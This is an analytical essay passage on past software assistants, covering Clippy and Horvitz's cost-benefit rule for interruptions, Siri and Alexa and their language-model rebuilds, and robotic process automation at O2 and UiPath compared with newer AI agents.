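If a wrong interruption does three times as much harm as a right one does good (C = 3 and B = 1), the software should act only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a right interruption does three times as much good as a wrong one does harm, the threshold falls to 25%. These values depend on the situation. C rises when the user is concentrating hard on something else, and falls on a large screen, where a new window covers less of the work.

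Software can also ask before it acts. Horvitz tried this in LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. A question usually does less harm than a wrong action but is less useful than a right one. Suppose an unwanted question does 0.5 units of harm and a welcome one does 0.8 units of good, with C and B still at 3 and 1. LookOut should then do nothing if p is below 38%, ask if it is between 38% and 93%, and act without asking above that. Horvitz's framework is still in use. Mutlu called it "foundational" in slides for a University of Wisconsin design course in spring 2026.

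The letter prompt fails this rule. Here p is the probability that the user wants the thing the software offers, which is help with a letter. Almost everyone who types "Dear Anna" at the top of a blank page and presses Return is writing a letter, but most of them don't want help. If one in twenty does, p is 5%, far below the required 75%. With C = 3 and B = 1, each prompt then does an average of 2.8 units of harm. Showing it would be worthwhile only if the benefit of wanted help were more than 19 times the harm of an unwanted interruption.

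The right decision also depends on who is typing. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

| Who is typing "Dear Anna" | Chance they want help | C | B | Threshold | Interrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner, first letter | 40% | 1 | 3 | 25% | Yes |
| The same person, twentieth letter | 5% | 1 | 1 | 50% | No |
| An experienced user on a deadline | 1% | 3 | 1 | 75% | No |

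A rule that responds only to the word "Dear" treats all three alike. Telling them apart requires a record of what each person has done before, which Microsoft had left out. The help itself was not very useful either. Sinofsky admits that anyone who accepted the offer got an "incredibly complicated" series of dialog boxes, and that most of the options in them went unused.

### How users received it

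Microsoft ran more than 25,000 hours of usability studies for Office 97 as a whole, according to Horvitz. Sinofsky writes that the company tested the Assistant more intensively than any earlier Office feature, and that staff flew to Japan and Europe to repeat the tests. He acknowledges that developers of failed products always say the early tests went well, but insists that these did and that they drew frequent praise. The Atlantic's *Even Early Focus Groups Hated Clippy* (2015) reports instead that women told Microsoft the paper clip was leering at them, and that the company didn't listen.

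Both accounts may be accurate, since Microsoft ran many tests with many designs. But a short test could not have exposed the worst of the problem, because a person charmed by seeing the letter prompt once in a laboratory may hate it by the fortieth time. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft manager, later said the Assistant was optimised for first-time use, according to SIGCIS.

Technical users disliked Clippy even before its release. Some wanted to turn it off at once, while others said it wasn't for them but might suit less experienced people. Microsoft added settings to turn it off.

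The best-known study of the reaction to Clippy is Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, a Stanford undergraduate thesis from 2003. Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment on different characters. He blamed both the idea and Microsoft's execution of it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. He concluded that such characters should leave people feeling in control and follow ordinary etiquette. Clippy did neither, and he considered the letter prompt its main fault. Some of the users he studied found Clippy helpful, or at least entertaining.

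*About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes Swartz's thesis as finding that beginners, who were supposed to benefit most from the Assistant, were not sure what it was for. Experienced users blamed it for things that other parts of Word did, such as automatic formatting. Swartz's interviews help explain why people disliked Clippy, but they can't show how many did. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) found a similar problem with AI agents, whose abilities often did not match what users expected.

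The only estimate of Clippy's approval rate comes from Pratley. Kennedy (2004), in *Clippy and user experience*, quotes him as saying that 50% approval was not good enough when a large part of the other half felt strongly negative. Pratley did not say where the 50% came from. Kennedy, a lawyer who wrote about technology, liked Clippy and had assumed that about half a dozen people outside Microsoft agreed with him. Sinofsky reported in 2005 that Microsoft was still getting letters from people who loved "the little guy".

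Microsoft seems never to have published data on how much people used the Assistant. Office sales don't measure this, because every buyer got the Assistant whether they wanted it or not. The useful figures would be the share of people who still had it switched on after six months, how often they accepted its offers, and whether they then finished sooner. A website on which Microsoft made fun of Clippy to advertise Office XP got about 22 million page views, according to Computerwoche, but that shows the joke was popular, not how many people used the Assistant.

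Users could have been satisfied with the Assistant even if it didn't save them time. In a laboratory experiment published in 2003, participants edited a document with help from a paper manual, an assistant that answered spoken questions, or an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. The three groups took about the same time and remembered the commands about equally well, but the people with assistants felt strongly that the help had been valuable.

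Sources give different dates for Clippy's end, partly because Microsoft turned it off by default before removing it. On 11 April 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, due on 31 May, and that users could turn it back on. Dyck (2001), in *Microsoft Gives Clippy the Ax*, wrongly wrote that Office XP would not include it. The page for a talk by Sinofsky and Chen (2019), *Clippy*, puts its retirement in April 2011, probably a slip for 2001. The Assistant was still available in Office 2003, but Microsoft removed it from Office 2007, and Tom's Hardware notes that users then had no way to bring it up. Baym, Shifman and colleagues (2019), in *Intelligent Failures*, give its lifespan as 1996 to 2006, perhaps because business customers could get Office 2007 in November 2006, two months before its general release.

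### Why it failed

Sinofsky and Horvitz disagree about how Clippy's inference technology contributed to its failure. Sinofsky says Horvitz told *The Economist* a few years after the launch that Clippy failed because Office had not used enough of his group's technology. Sinofsky was hurt because he considered the Assistant "as much their work as our work". He thinks the technology itself was inadequate because Office had too many commands for the software to work out what a user needed.

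The evidence better supports Horvitz's account of what Microsoft shipped. His group listed the missing parts in 1998, while Microsoft was still selling the Assistant, and Sinofsky's own description of the letter prompt sounds like a fixed rule. But this doesn't show that the complete Lumiere would have succeeded, because nobody tried it on the public. The prototype handled 40 problems in one program, and human experts who could see the whole screen had found the job difficult. Pratley wrote in 2004 that many people in the Office group thought the idea would have failed even with an ideal design.

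Clippy's bad manners explain more of the evidence than its inaccurate guesses do. The letter prompt, which did more than anything else to make Clippy hated, was usually right about what the user was doing, so a more accurate guess would not have helped. SIGCIS compares the original Clippy to an oblivious roommate who barges in and starts a conversation, and contrasts it with the red line that Word draws under a misspelled word. The spelling checker also guesses, and it is often wrong about names, but people can ignore the line until they want to look at it. In Horvitz's terms, C is close to zero, so the checker can be wrong often without doing much harm. Baym and colleagues reached a similar view after studying 1,148 examples of internet jokes about Clippy, which they found centered on its lack of "interpersonal intelligence". This is weaker evidence than Swartz's interviews, because most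 people who share such jokes today are remembering Clippy or have only heard of it.

Sinofsky puts some of the blame on expert users, who decided what other people thought of the product and sometimes what they could install. In the comments on Hardcore Software, a former Microsoft employee describes visiting an investment bank in San Francisco, where the chief information officer was furious about Clippy because the memory it used made each PC more expensive. The support staff in the cubicles outside all had the Assistant running, as a cat, a dolphin or a robot, and they loved it. This was only one office, and the staff were talking to a visitor from Microsoft. They said the Assistant made their PCs friendlier and more fun, not that it helped them get more done. Expert hostility also can't explain why beginners were confused, or why new users got tired of hearing the same suggestion.

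Microsoft's official explanation in 2001 was that Office XP was so easy to use that Clippy was no longer necessary. Lisa Gurry, the product manager who said this, was promoting Office XP at the time. Sinofsky makes the argument better in his memoir, where he writes that many adults in the 1990s were afraid that one mistake would destroy hours of work, while children who grew up with computers had no such fear and didn't need a friendly guide. He may well be right about the fear. But in his 2005 post he wrote that customers wanted to use features they knew were there but "hidden", a problem Microsoft hoped to fix by completely redesigning Office. So customers still had trouble finding the right command four years after Microsoft had declared Clippy obsolete.

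### Shneiderman and Maes

In March 1997, two months after Office 97 went on general sale, the researchers Maes and Shneiderman publicly debated whether software should act on its users' behalf at all. The debate took place at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, with Jim Miller of Apple as referee. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) announced the debate.

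Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which people see the things they are working on, act on them by pointing, and can immediately see and reverse the result. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. The press release from CHI 97 (1997) summarises his side's case that direct manipulation had solved difficult interface problems for two decades and could still improve, and that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman also wanted responsibility to stay with the user, which is easier when the user has taken every step.

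Pattie Maes of MIT thought that people had too much information and too many tasks to handle every step themselves, but she did not expect them to trust an agent straight away. In a 1994 article she described an email agent that watched how its user dealt with messages and estimated its confidence in each prediction. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold and acted when it was above a "do-it" threshold, both set by the user. A new agent did very little because it had few examples to learn from, and the user could give it more freedom as it proved reliable. According to Knouf's notes for an MIT course, Maes did not design her agents to look human or even to be visible, and users would see only the results.

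Clippy's failure can't settle the argument between Shneiderman and Maes, because Clippy ignored the advice of both. People resented losing control of their own screen, which seems to support Shneiderman. But Clippy also broke Maes's rules. It interrupted users from the first day, before they had reason to trust it, kept no record from which to learn their habits, and always displayed its character.

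Horvitz thought the two approaches worked best together. When LookOut could not identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to pick the day by hand. Even when it guessed wrong, the calendar usually opened near the right date.

### Pointing to help

Clippy could open a help topic or start a wizard (a series of dialog boxes for a task Microsoft had planned in advance). It could not carry out an open-ended request, such as "write to every customer whose order is late". The woman with the Christmas cards learned that she needed mail merge, but she still had to do the merge herself. At best, Clippy saved users only the time it took to find a command. Gates relied on much the same distinction in 2023 when he called Clippy a bot, not an agent.

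Clippy is therefore weak evidence about whether people would save time by handing over whole tasks. It is more useful as a warning about unrequested help, because software that can act can also do more damage. An unwanted tip wastes a few seconds, but an unwanted mail merge could send a hundred cards to the wrong people. If the harm from unwanted help (C) rises from 3 to 30 while the benefit of wanted help (B) stays at 1, the probability that the user wants help must exceed 97%, rather than 75%, to justify acting. If doing the work also makes the help ten times as valuable, the threshold falls back to 75%, but Clippy could not have predicted even with that much certainty that someone wanted help with a letter.

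## Siri and Alexa

Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Alexa, Amazon's, wait for someone to call them, whereas Clippy interrupted people. They also carry out requests themselves, so someone who asks for a ten-minute timer gets one rather than directions to the clock app. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 on the Echo, a home speaker. Hundreds of millions of people came to own a device with one or the other, and most used the assistant for a few small tasks.

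### What the companies promised

In its launch announcement, Apple (2011) called Siri "an intelligent assistant that helps you get things done just by asking". Apple said Siri would make calls, send messages, schedule meetings, take notes and find local businesses, and would understand that "Will I need an umbrella this weekend?" was a question about the weather. Apple released Siri as a beta, but its marketing, reproduced in iClarified's *A Look at Siri Assistant for iPhone* (2011), advised users to "Talk to Siri as you would to a person". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had tried Siri before Apple bought its maker. He thought it might be very useful for "a very limited set" of specific functions, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Apple intros new Siri ‘personal assistant’ for iPhone 4S* (2011), and his description proved more accurate than Apple's.

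Amazon wanted Alexa to be the next platform after the phone. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Amazon generally sold its speakers at or below cost and expected to earn the money back when people shopped by voice. "We had to get the system in people's homes and we'd win", a former executive recalled. From 2015, outside developers could add "skills", the voice equivalent of phone apps.

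The most quoted forecast of the period was that people would speak half of their searches by 2020. Marketers usually credited it to the measurement firm comScore, as did the pollster YouGov. But comScore told the search consultant Brodie Clark that it had never published the forecast, and credited it to Andrew Ng, the former chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu.

In a September 2014 *Fast Company* interview quoted by the marketing agency Adviso, Ng said he expected at least half of all searches to use speech or images within five years if progress continued at the same rate. Voice then made up about 10% of Baidu's searches. SISTRIX found that the analyst Mary Meeker repeated the forecast in her Internet Trends report. By November 2016, a tweet reproduced by Edit was crediting comScore with the well-known version, which omitted Ng's condition and image searches and moved the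 deadline from 2019 to 2020.

The popular version of Ng's forecast, which left out images, was wrong. ICS-digital's *Voice Search Won't Take Over by 2020* puts voice's share of searches in 2019 at about 13%, citing unnamed estimates. Google had said in 2016 that voice made up one in five searches in its US mobile app on Android, and the share on desktop computers was presumably much lower. Ng's own forecast is harder to judge because it included images, and nobody seems to have published a combined figure for voice and images. ICS-digital also mentions an Adobe survey in which 48% of US adults said they used voice for general web searches. That is compatible with a 13% share, because someone who speaks only one search in ten still counts as a voice user in the survey while adding little to the total number of voice searches.

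### How a request became an action

Before about 2023, both assistants handled speech in roughly the same way. When someone said "set a timer for ten minutes" to an Echo, the speaker recognised its wake word and sent the recording to Amazon's servers, where a program turned the sound into text. A second program matched the text to one of a fixed list of "intents", the kinds of request engineers had prepared for, and extracted the details needed, in this case the length of ten minutes. The system then passed these to a hand-written function for starting timers and read out a prepared reply. *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S* (Klie, 2011) similarly described Siri as working out which app to use from the type of query.

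Each new ability therefore needed new engineering. To answer questions about the tides, a team had to define the intent, collect the many ways people might phrase the question, write a function to look up tide tables, and check that "when's high water?" did not trigger a different function. Nor did the abilities combine automatically. An assistant that could read a calendar and set a timer could not set a timer for the next meeting until somebody built that too. Fifty functions make 1,225 possible pairs, and no company was going to build them all.

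Speech recognition improved, but an assistant still could not carry out a request that nobody had prepared for, even if it transcribed every word correctly. In an optimistic forecast for smart speakers, Deloitte noted that Google's error rate for English had dropped from 8.5% of words in July 2016 to 4.9% in May 2017. If errors occurred at random, the share of seven-word requests transcribed without mistakes would have risen from 54% to 70%.

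Users had no way of knowing which requests those were, because a speaker accepts any sentence but doesn't list its commands as a menu does. If Alexa replied that it couldn't help, the owner could not tell whether it had misheard, needed different wording or lacked the ability. People kept to what had worked before. Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing internal Amazon documents, that new users found half of the features they would ever use within three hours of switching Alexa on.

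Skills were harder still to discover, because the user generally had to remember the skill's name and say something like "Alexa, ask Tide Times when high water is in Bristol". VoiceLabs, a company that measured the use of voice apps, reported in January 2017 that 69% of the more than 7,000 Alexa skills had at most one customer review. Only about 3% of people who tried a new voice app were still using it in the second week, compared with 11% to 13% for phone apps. Such low retention gave developers little reason to make skills better.

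### What people used them for

By Alexa's fourth year, people were speaking to it a billion times a week, mostly to play music or ask about the weather, according to a press report preserved on the Nexa mailing list. Amazon said in January 2019 that it had sold more than 100 million Alexa devices, which works out to about ten requests per device per week. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer", a former senior employee told the *Journal*. Fortune (2022) concluded that Alexa had never quite found a "killer use".

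Voice shopping was supposed to pay for the speakers but did badly, although the published figures appear to conflict. An Amazon spokeswoman told the *Journal* that more than half of Echo owners had used the device to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the revenue was not meaningful. In 2018 *The Information* had reported that only about 2% of Alexa owners had bought anything by voice that year, and that about 90% of those buyers had not bought by voice again. Amazon disputed this. "Shopping" may also include checking a price or tracking a parcel, so the spokeswoman's figure could be true even if very few owners bought anything.

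Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to the documents the *Journal* obtained. Strata-gee reported that the wider division containing Alexa was on course to lose $10 billion in 2022. Alexa's share of these losses is unclear because the devices business also sold Kindles, TV sticks and doorbells, some of them profitably. Amazon was slow to react partly because it judged devices by an internal estimate of what their owners later spent. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's subscription service, both device teams could claim credit for the same subscription.

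The losses are better evidence of how Amazon priced Alexa than of whether it was useful, since Amazon earns nothing when owners use it as a kitchen timer, however much they like it.

### Few users, or shallow use

Most people who bought an Alexa speaker kept it, but they used it mainly for small things and ignored most of what developers added to it. Bloomberg's documents showed that in some years 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by their second week. Keeping at least three-quarters of users is very good retention compared with the 3% for voice apps.

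The time needed to check the result helps explain which short jobs people handed over. A timer is quick to check because the speaker repeats "ten minutes" aloud. A shopping order takes longer because the owner has to listen for the brand, size and price. The times below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| | Setting a kitchen timer | Ordering paper towels |
|---|---|---|
| Doing it on a phone | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
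| Asking by voice | 3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Checking the result | 1 second | 40 seconds |
| Cleaning up after a failure | 2 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Success rate needed to break even | 35% | 80% |

If Alexa places a wrong order and nobody notices, the user loses money, whereas an unnoticed timer error will at worst burn dinner. So people were probably sensible not to use most of Alexa's abilities.

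If the timer works 95% of the time, it saves about ten seconds each time it is used. Someone who sets three a day saves about three hours a year, too little to show up in productivity figures. The clerk whose agent saved 72 minutes a week would save about 62 hours a year.

Time saved is a poor measure of the benefit to some users, though. A cook with dough on both hands would have to wash them before using a phone, and a driver shouldn't touch one at all. People who can't see a screen or hold a phone may otherwise need to ask somebody else, so for them the benefit is independence. In a study presented at the 2018 CHI conference, Alisha Pradhan and colleagues examined 346 customer reviews of the Echo that involved people with disabilities, and found that its uses even included speech therapy. They also interviewed 16 people with visual impairments and concluded that this group in particular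 would gain from better ways to discover what the speaker could do. These benefits are real and require only the basic functions that critics of Alexa make fun of, although customer reviews can't show how common the benefits are.

Amazon now makes a similar argument. At a Tokyo launch in October 2026, its regional manager Gianmaria Visconti said that phones and apps do not suit everyone in a household, and that voice lets children get help with homework and older people confirm that they have taken their medicine. Amazon also counted nearly 30 billion interactions with Alexa in Japan over three years, according to the Japanese news report *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). Its examples were all simple uses: alarms, weather, music, family calls and air conditioners. This kind of use has continued since 2017.

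### Alexa+ and the rebuilt Siri

Large language models can free an assistant from a fixed list of intents, because they can interpret a sentence that nobody prepared for and choose a suitable function. Amazon and Apple have both rebuilt their assistants around such models, and both took longer than planned. Amazon missed at least three target dates in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Employees said the whole assistant sometimes got worse when the music or smart-home team tuned the new model for its own purposes. Apple promised a much smarter Siri in 2024, and Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, found it "finally catching up" two years later.

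The new Alexa, called Alexa+, calls on "experts", Amazon's term for groups of systems, APIs and instructions. *Amazon's Next-Gen Voice Assistant* explains that it can also use websites, for example to find and book someone to repair an appliance. In an example from Amazon (2026), a parent says that a football shirt needs a deep clean but its label says cold wash only, and Alexa+ picks the right one of the washing machine's 30 cycles. The model largely removes the need to know the right words, such as the name of the cycle, but it removes only part of the engineering, because the manufacturer still has to connect the machine to Alexa.

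Amazon opened Alexa+ to all US customers in February 2026, free with Prime. Amazon (2026) reports that people interact with it more than twice as much as with the old Alexa, although they also "continue to rely on Alexa as they always did". In an earlier announcement, Amazon claimed that users had twice as many conversations, made three times as many purchases and requested recipes five times as often. According to a February news report reposted by aggregoctt, music streams rose 25% and few customers went back to the old version.

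All these figures come from Amazon, and the early ones describe people who had asked for access and were probably keener than most. They are also ratios without a baseline. If one conversation in fifty used to end in a purchase, doubling the conversations and tripling the purchases would raise that to one in 33. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's October 2026 count of more than 400 million people who had used Alexa for Shopping within a year. That is an absolute number, but it measures reach, so it includes people who asked only one question.

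People now ask Alexa for a wider range of things, but much of the growth is in conversation. An Amazon executive told Modern Retail (2026) that most users of the Alexa website have long exchanges about opinions, personal decisions and ideas, but declined to say how use is split among the website, the app and the speakers. Amazon rolled out Alexa+ more widely on televisions in August, and lists weather, recipes, sports scores and timers among the most popular requests there. Talking through a decision can be valuable, but to show that people now delegate whole jobs, Amazon would need to publish how many bookings and repairs Alexa+ completes per user and how often users have to correct them, which it has not done. Consumer Reports judged Alexa+ a "mostly good" chatbot and agent "with some glitches", which is an encouraging sign of quality but reflects one reviewer's experience.

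Even less evidence exists about Apple's version, Siri AI, which only reached the public in September 2026, as a beta in US English. Apple (2026) says it can find a hotel confirmation number in an old email, draft a message, or edit and share a set of photos. It can search other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Apple's search index. Early reviewers differed in how much they liked it. After a month with a test version, Viticci (2026) called it "a much better Siri" in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, while Smith (2026) found it "practical but plain" in *iOS 27 preview*.

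John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, told investors in November that the new assistant was "primarily request-based today" (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*). He also said that Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, or roughly one for each of the about 2.5 billion Apple devices in use. That total includes requests to both the old Siri and the new one, and Apple has not said how many people use Siri AI or what they ask it to do.

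## Robotic process automation

Robotic process automation (RPA) software repeats scripted clicks and keystrokes. Each "robot" is usually one licence to run the software. As with Siri and Alexa, someone has to prepare each task in advance, but an RPA script works through the screens employees already use, so it doesn't need an API or changes to the underlying programs. This makes RPA the closest predecessor of computer-using agents. Software companies and consultants promoted it heavily in the 2010s, and large companies were still paying for it in 2026.

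### How a script works

To automate the supplier invoices, a developer or a trained office worker would record what the clerk does or write it out as a list of steps. Each step has to identify the right control, most simply by its screen position, such as 840 pixels from the left edge and 610 from the top. A selector is more robust because it identifies the control by its properties, such as "the button named Save in the window named Invoice entry".

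The script then opens an email, copies the invoice number, date and amount, pastes each into its field and clicks Save. It follows fixed rules, for example that any invoice over £5,000 goes to a manager first. If an invoice fits none of the rules, the script adds it to a list of exceptions for a person to handle and moves on to the next one.

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real script that fetches breast scan reports for a Brazilian doctor from a laboratory's website. The script reads the patients' names from a spreadsheet, logs in once, and searches for each patient. It selects mammogram and breast ultrasound reports from 2024 and 2025, then checks the text of each one, because letters about preparing for surgery have similar names. The website has no button for downloading a report as a PDF, so the script tries up to four methods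 in turn. If it can't get a report, it records the failure for a person to review and continues.

### What happens when the screen changes

Suppose an update to an accounting program puts the Delete button where Save used to be. A script that clicks a fixed position will now delete the invoices it was supposed to save, while a script that uses a selector to find the button by name will still click Save. If the update also renames the button "Save and close", the selector matches nothing and the script stops. Stopping is much better than deleting invoices because somebody will notice it.

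An unexpected pop-up can disrupt a robotic process automation script. If a prompt to update the supplier's address appears during invoice entry, a clerk would click No and carry on. The script has no step for this prompt, so it may type the invoice amount into the address box or wait for a field that the pop-up is blocking. A developer can add a rule for that pop-up, but the next one will need another rule.

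Scripts can also fail when nobody has changed the screen. Schulz and colleagues tested a script that sometimes read the wrong part of a page, either because it always chose the largest part or because the right one was still loading. It wrongly downloaded five documents. The researchers corrected the rule and saw no more errors of this kind.

### Telefónica O2

The best-documented success is at O2, a British mobile phone company. In 2010 it tried RPA on two simple tasks, moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and adding a credit to an account. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) reports that consultants from Blue Prism, a company that sells RPA software, finished the trial in two weeks. The robot had its own login and worked so fast that O2's fraud team took it for an intruder. Wayne Butterfield, the manager responsible, had not told the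 IT department about the trial and nearly lost his job.

By April 2015, O2 had more than 160 robots, which handled 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month, or about 35% of its back-office total. A team of three had automated 15 core processes. Calls from customers chasing requests had fallen by more than 80%. O2 put its three-year return on investment at between 650% and 800%.

O2 estimated the staff savings only as "hundreds" of full-time jobs, because it had moved some people to other work and the business was growing. Its outsourcing company in India had about 250 people on the remaining back-office work and would have needed close to 500 without the robots. As a rough check, if the robots did the work of 250 people, they saved about five minutes per transaction, which is plausible for a SIM swap.

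The return on investment is harder to believe. Blue Prism sponsored the research, as it did Lacity, Willcocks and Craig's *Robotic Process Automation*, a study of an anonymous European utility. O2 also seems not to have counted the salaries of the people who built the scripts, since Butterfield could reassign existing staff at no cost to his budget. SSON's *RPA Yields 3-Year ROI of 800%*, an article for back-office managers, says O2 reported a net benefit of £950,000 over three years. If that figure and the 650–800% return describe the same investment, O2 spent only £119,000 to £146,000, too little to pay three developers for three years. The working paper gives a similar sum, but only as a forecast.

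*Robotic Process Automation at Telefonica O2* (Lacity and Willcocks, 2016), a later journal article, gives annual returns of up to 200%, below the earlier figures, which average 217% to 267% a year. Even a much smaller return would have justified the project, so O2 almost certainly gained from RPA.

Some of O2's improvement did not depend on robots. Before the rollout, the company cut its staff by 10% by simplifying its processes and dropping those that served no purpose. In one such process, employees had checked hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that had not gone out.

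### The 30 to 50% failure rate

Articles about RPA often say that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The figure seems to come from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure in which the consulting firm EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50% of initial RPA projects fail". EY did not say how many projects it had seen or define failure. It also said that companies often called it in after their first attempt had failed, so its clients were not typical.

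This could distort the figure a great deal. Suppose 1,000 companies try RPA and 100 of them fail. If EY works with 60 of the failures and 90 of the successes, it will see a failure rate of 40% when the true rate is 10%. EY was also advertising its services to companies worried about failing.

The claim became firmer as people repeated it. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) called the remark "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". Raconteur, a business publication, used the same range in an article on why so many RPA projects fail. The figure is one firm's impression of its own clients, so it can't show how often RPA fails in general.

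EY reported that robotic process automation projects went wrong when companies chose processes that were too complicated or insisted on automating the last 30% of a process, which could double the time needed. People could build a demonstration after a day or two of training, but it often needed reworking before anyone could rely on it. EY estimated that three common mistakes together could stretch a project from two to four weeks to 10 to 15 weeks.

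EY also warned that employees whose work had been automated would "drift off" to other tasks unless managers reorganised their jobs. Customers might get better service, but the planned savings would not appear. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) is consistent with this warning. 86% of its survey respondents said RPA had met or exceeded their expectations for productivity, but only 59% said so for cost. Deloitte also reported that RPA paid for itself in less than 12 months and that robots supplied an average of 20% of staff capacity.

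In a Deloitte survey with over 400 responses, 53% of respondents had started using RPA. Respondents expected this share to reach 72% within two years. Companies pleased with RPA may have been more likely to answer, and Deloitte, like EY, advises companies on automation, so these results probably err in the opposite direction from EY's.

### Why the gains stayed local

Writing a script costs about the same whether a company uses it ten times or ten thousand. The script also needs upkeep, and UiPath, the best-known RPA company, says many customers wrongly expect robots to keep running without support. The table illustrates this with a task that takes four minutes by hand and a script that takes 120 hours to write and test, then an hour a week to maintain. These numbers are invented, but 120 hours, or three weeks of work, is within EY's estimate for a simple process.

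| Times a week | Hours of manual work replaced each week | Weeks until the script has repaid its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 | 2 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 21 |
| 30 | 2 | 120 |
| 15 | 1 | Never |

If the screens change often and maintenance takes two hours a week, a script for a task done 30 times a week never saves as much time as it takes to build and maintain. The same maintenance barely reduces the time saved by a script for a task done 1,000 times a week.

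O2 automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Butterfield said that many processes took up less than half of one person's time, and that O2 would probably always leave these to people. EY's minimum was half a full-time job. O2 had begun with more than 60 core processes, and after five years people were still handling about 65% of its back-office transactions. RPA could save a lot of labour in one department without much effect on the productivity of the whole company or the country.

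### UiPath and its investors

Investors once expected much more from UiPath, a robotic process automation company that began in Romania. It went public in April 2021 at $56 a share, a valuation of about $29 billion. That was about 48 times its revenue for the previous financial year, which had grown 81% to $608 million. By mid-2024 the shares had fallen to about $12.

UiPath's business kept growing while its shares fell. Dina (2026) reports in *UiPath ARR to pass $2B as AI needs ‘exactness, governance, and trust’* that the company took in $461 million in the quarter ending on 31 October 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, and made an operating profit of $80 million. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, was $1.998 billion. Existing customers were spending 8% more than a year before.

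UiPath's shares dropped after its September 2026 results even though revenue had beaten forecasts, according to *UiPath beats on revenue but its stock tanks after-hours* (Wheatley, 2026). They fell another 11.2% in after-hours trading in December because of a weak outlook, and *Erwartungen übertroffen* (2026), a German investment article, put their price at 13 times earnings.

A share price reflects investors' expectations, interest rates and worries that AI agents will replace RPA, so it is weak evidence of whether the scripts save time. Renewed subscriptions are better evidence that customers find the software useful, but UiPath now also sells AI agents and software-testing tools, so not all of the growth comes from scripts.

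### Screens or APIs

Many software engineers regard automation that operates a screen as a stopgap. An API gives a program the invoice amount directly, so the program doesn't have to find buttons or close pop-ups, and the API's owner can keep it stable while redesigning the screen. These engineers think companies should spend their money on APIs, because every script that depends on a screen will eventually need repair. O2's IT department similarly dismissed RPA as "screen scraping", an older technique that recorded a user's actions and replayed them exactly. A Blue Prism director agreed that screen scrapers had been fragile, and said they collapsed if anybody touched the screen while they were running.

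O2 also tested a tool its IT department already had, which connected to the internal logic of programs and bypassed their screens. A team used it to automate SIM swaps and one other process in three weeks, about as quickly as the RPA trial. But the tool required software developers, and O2 calculated that it would take up to three years to pay for itself, compared with 10 months for RPA. Like O2's figure for return on investment, this comparison may leave out the cost of the time staff spent writing the RPA scripts.

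AI has weakened the cost argument, since coding agents can now write many of the connections that used to require a developer. But they can't add an API to a program that somebody else owns. The Brazilian doctor, for example, had no control over the laboratory's website. A supplier may have no reason to build an API for its customers, and the company that made an old accounting program may no longer exist.

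GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, evidently expects programs without an API to be around for some time. On 1 October 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, could operate desktop applications on Macs and Windows PCs, including "legacy and GUI-only software" with no API or command line. It gave an expense report as an example. Programmers are better able than anyone to use an API where one exists, so building this feature for them suggests that GitHub sees a need for it. The announcement is weaker evidence that people do need it, because it has no figures on use, and GitHub still described the feature as a public preview on 28 October.

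APIs will probably keep replacing screens for the most common programs, leaving the remaining screen-based work spread across thousands of less common ones. Companies seldom found it worthwhile to write RPA scripts for those programs.

### Scripts and language-model agents

Language models remove the need to specify every click. *ProAgent* (2023), an early proposal to combine them with RPA, argued that hand-written rules are poorly suited to tasks that require decisions along the way. *Explainable Behavior Cloning* (2024) added that the rules take work to maintain and often fail on exceptions and changed screens. An agent can look for a button that has moved, and a clerk can describe a new task in a few sentences. A task done 30 times a week may then be worth automating, if the agent succeeds often enough to justify the time spent checking it.

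A script is still hard to outperform on a task that never changes. Schulz and colleagues tested a script and an agent on the Brazilian doctor's task, running each twice, a week apart, with the same 69 patients.

| | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, out of 456 | 5 | 16 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The agent took almost four hours to process the patients, and the script took about 18 minutes. But the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably have made fewer mistakes. The website's layout also stayed the same, so the researchers could not test whether the agent would handle a layout change better than the script.

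The costs in the table exclude the time people spent building and maintaining the two systems, where an agent ought to have the advantage. Each report cost about 16 cents more with the agent. If using an agent saved one day of a developer's time, at $50 an hour, the company would have to fetch about 2,500 reports before the script became cheaper, far more than the 71 the doctor needed.

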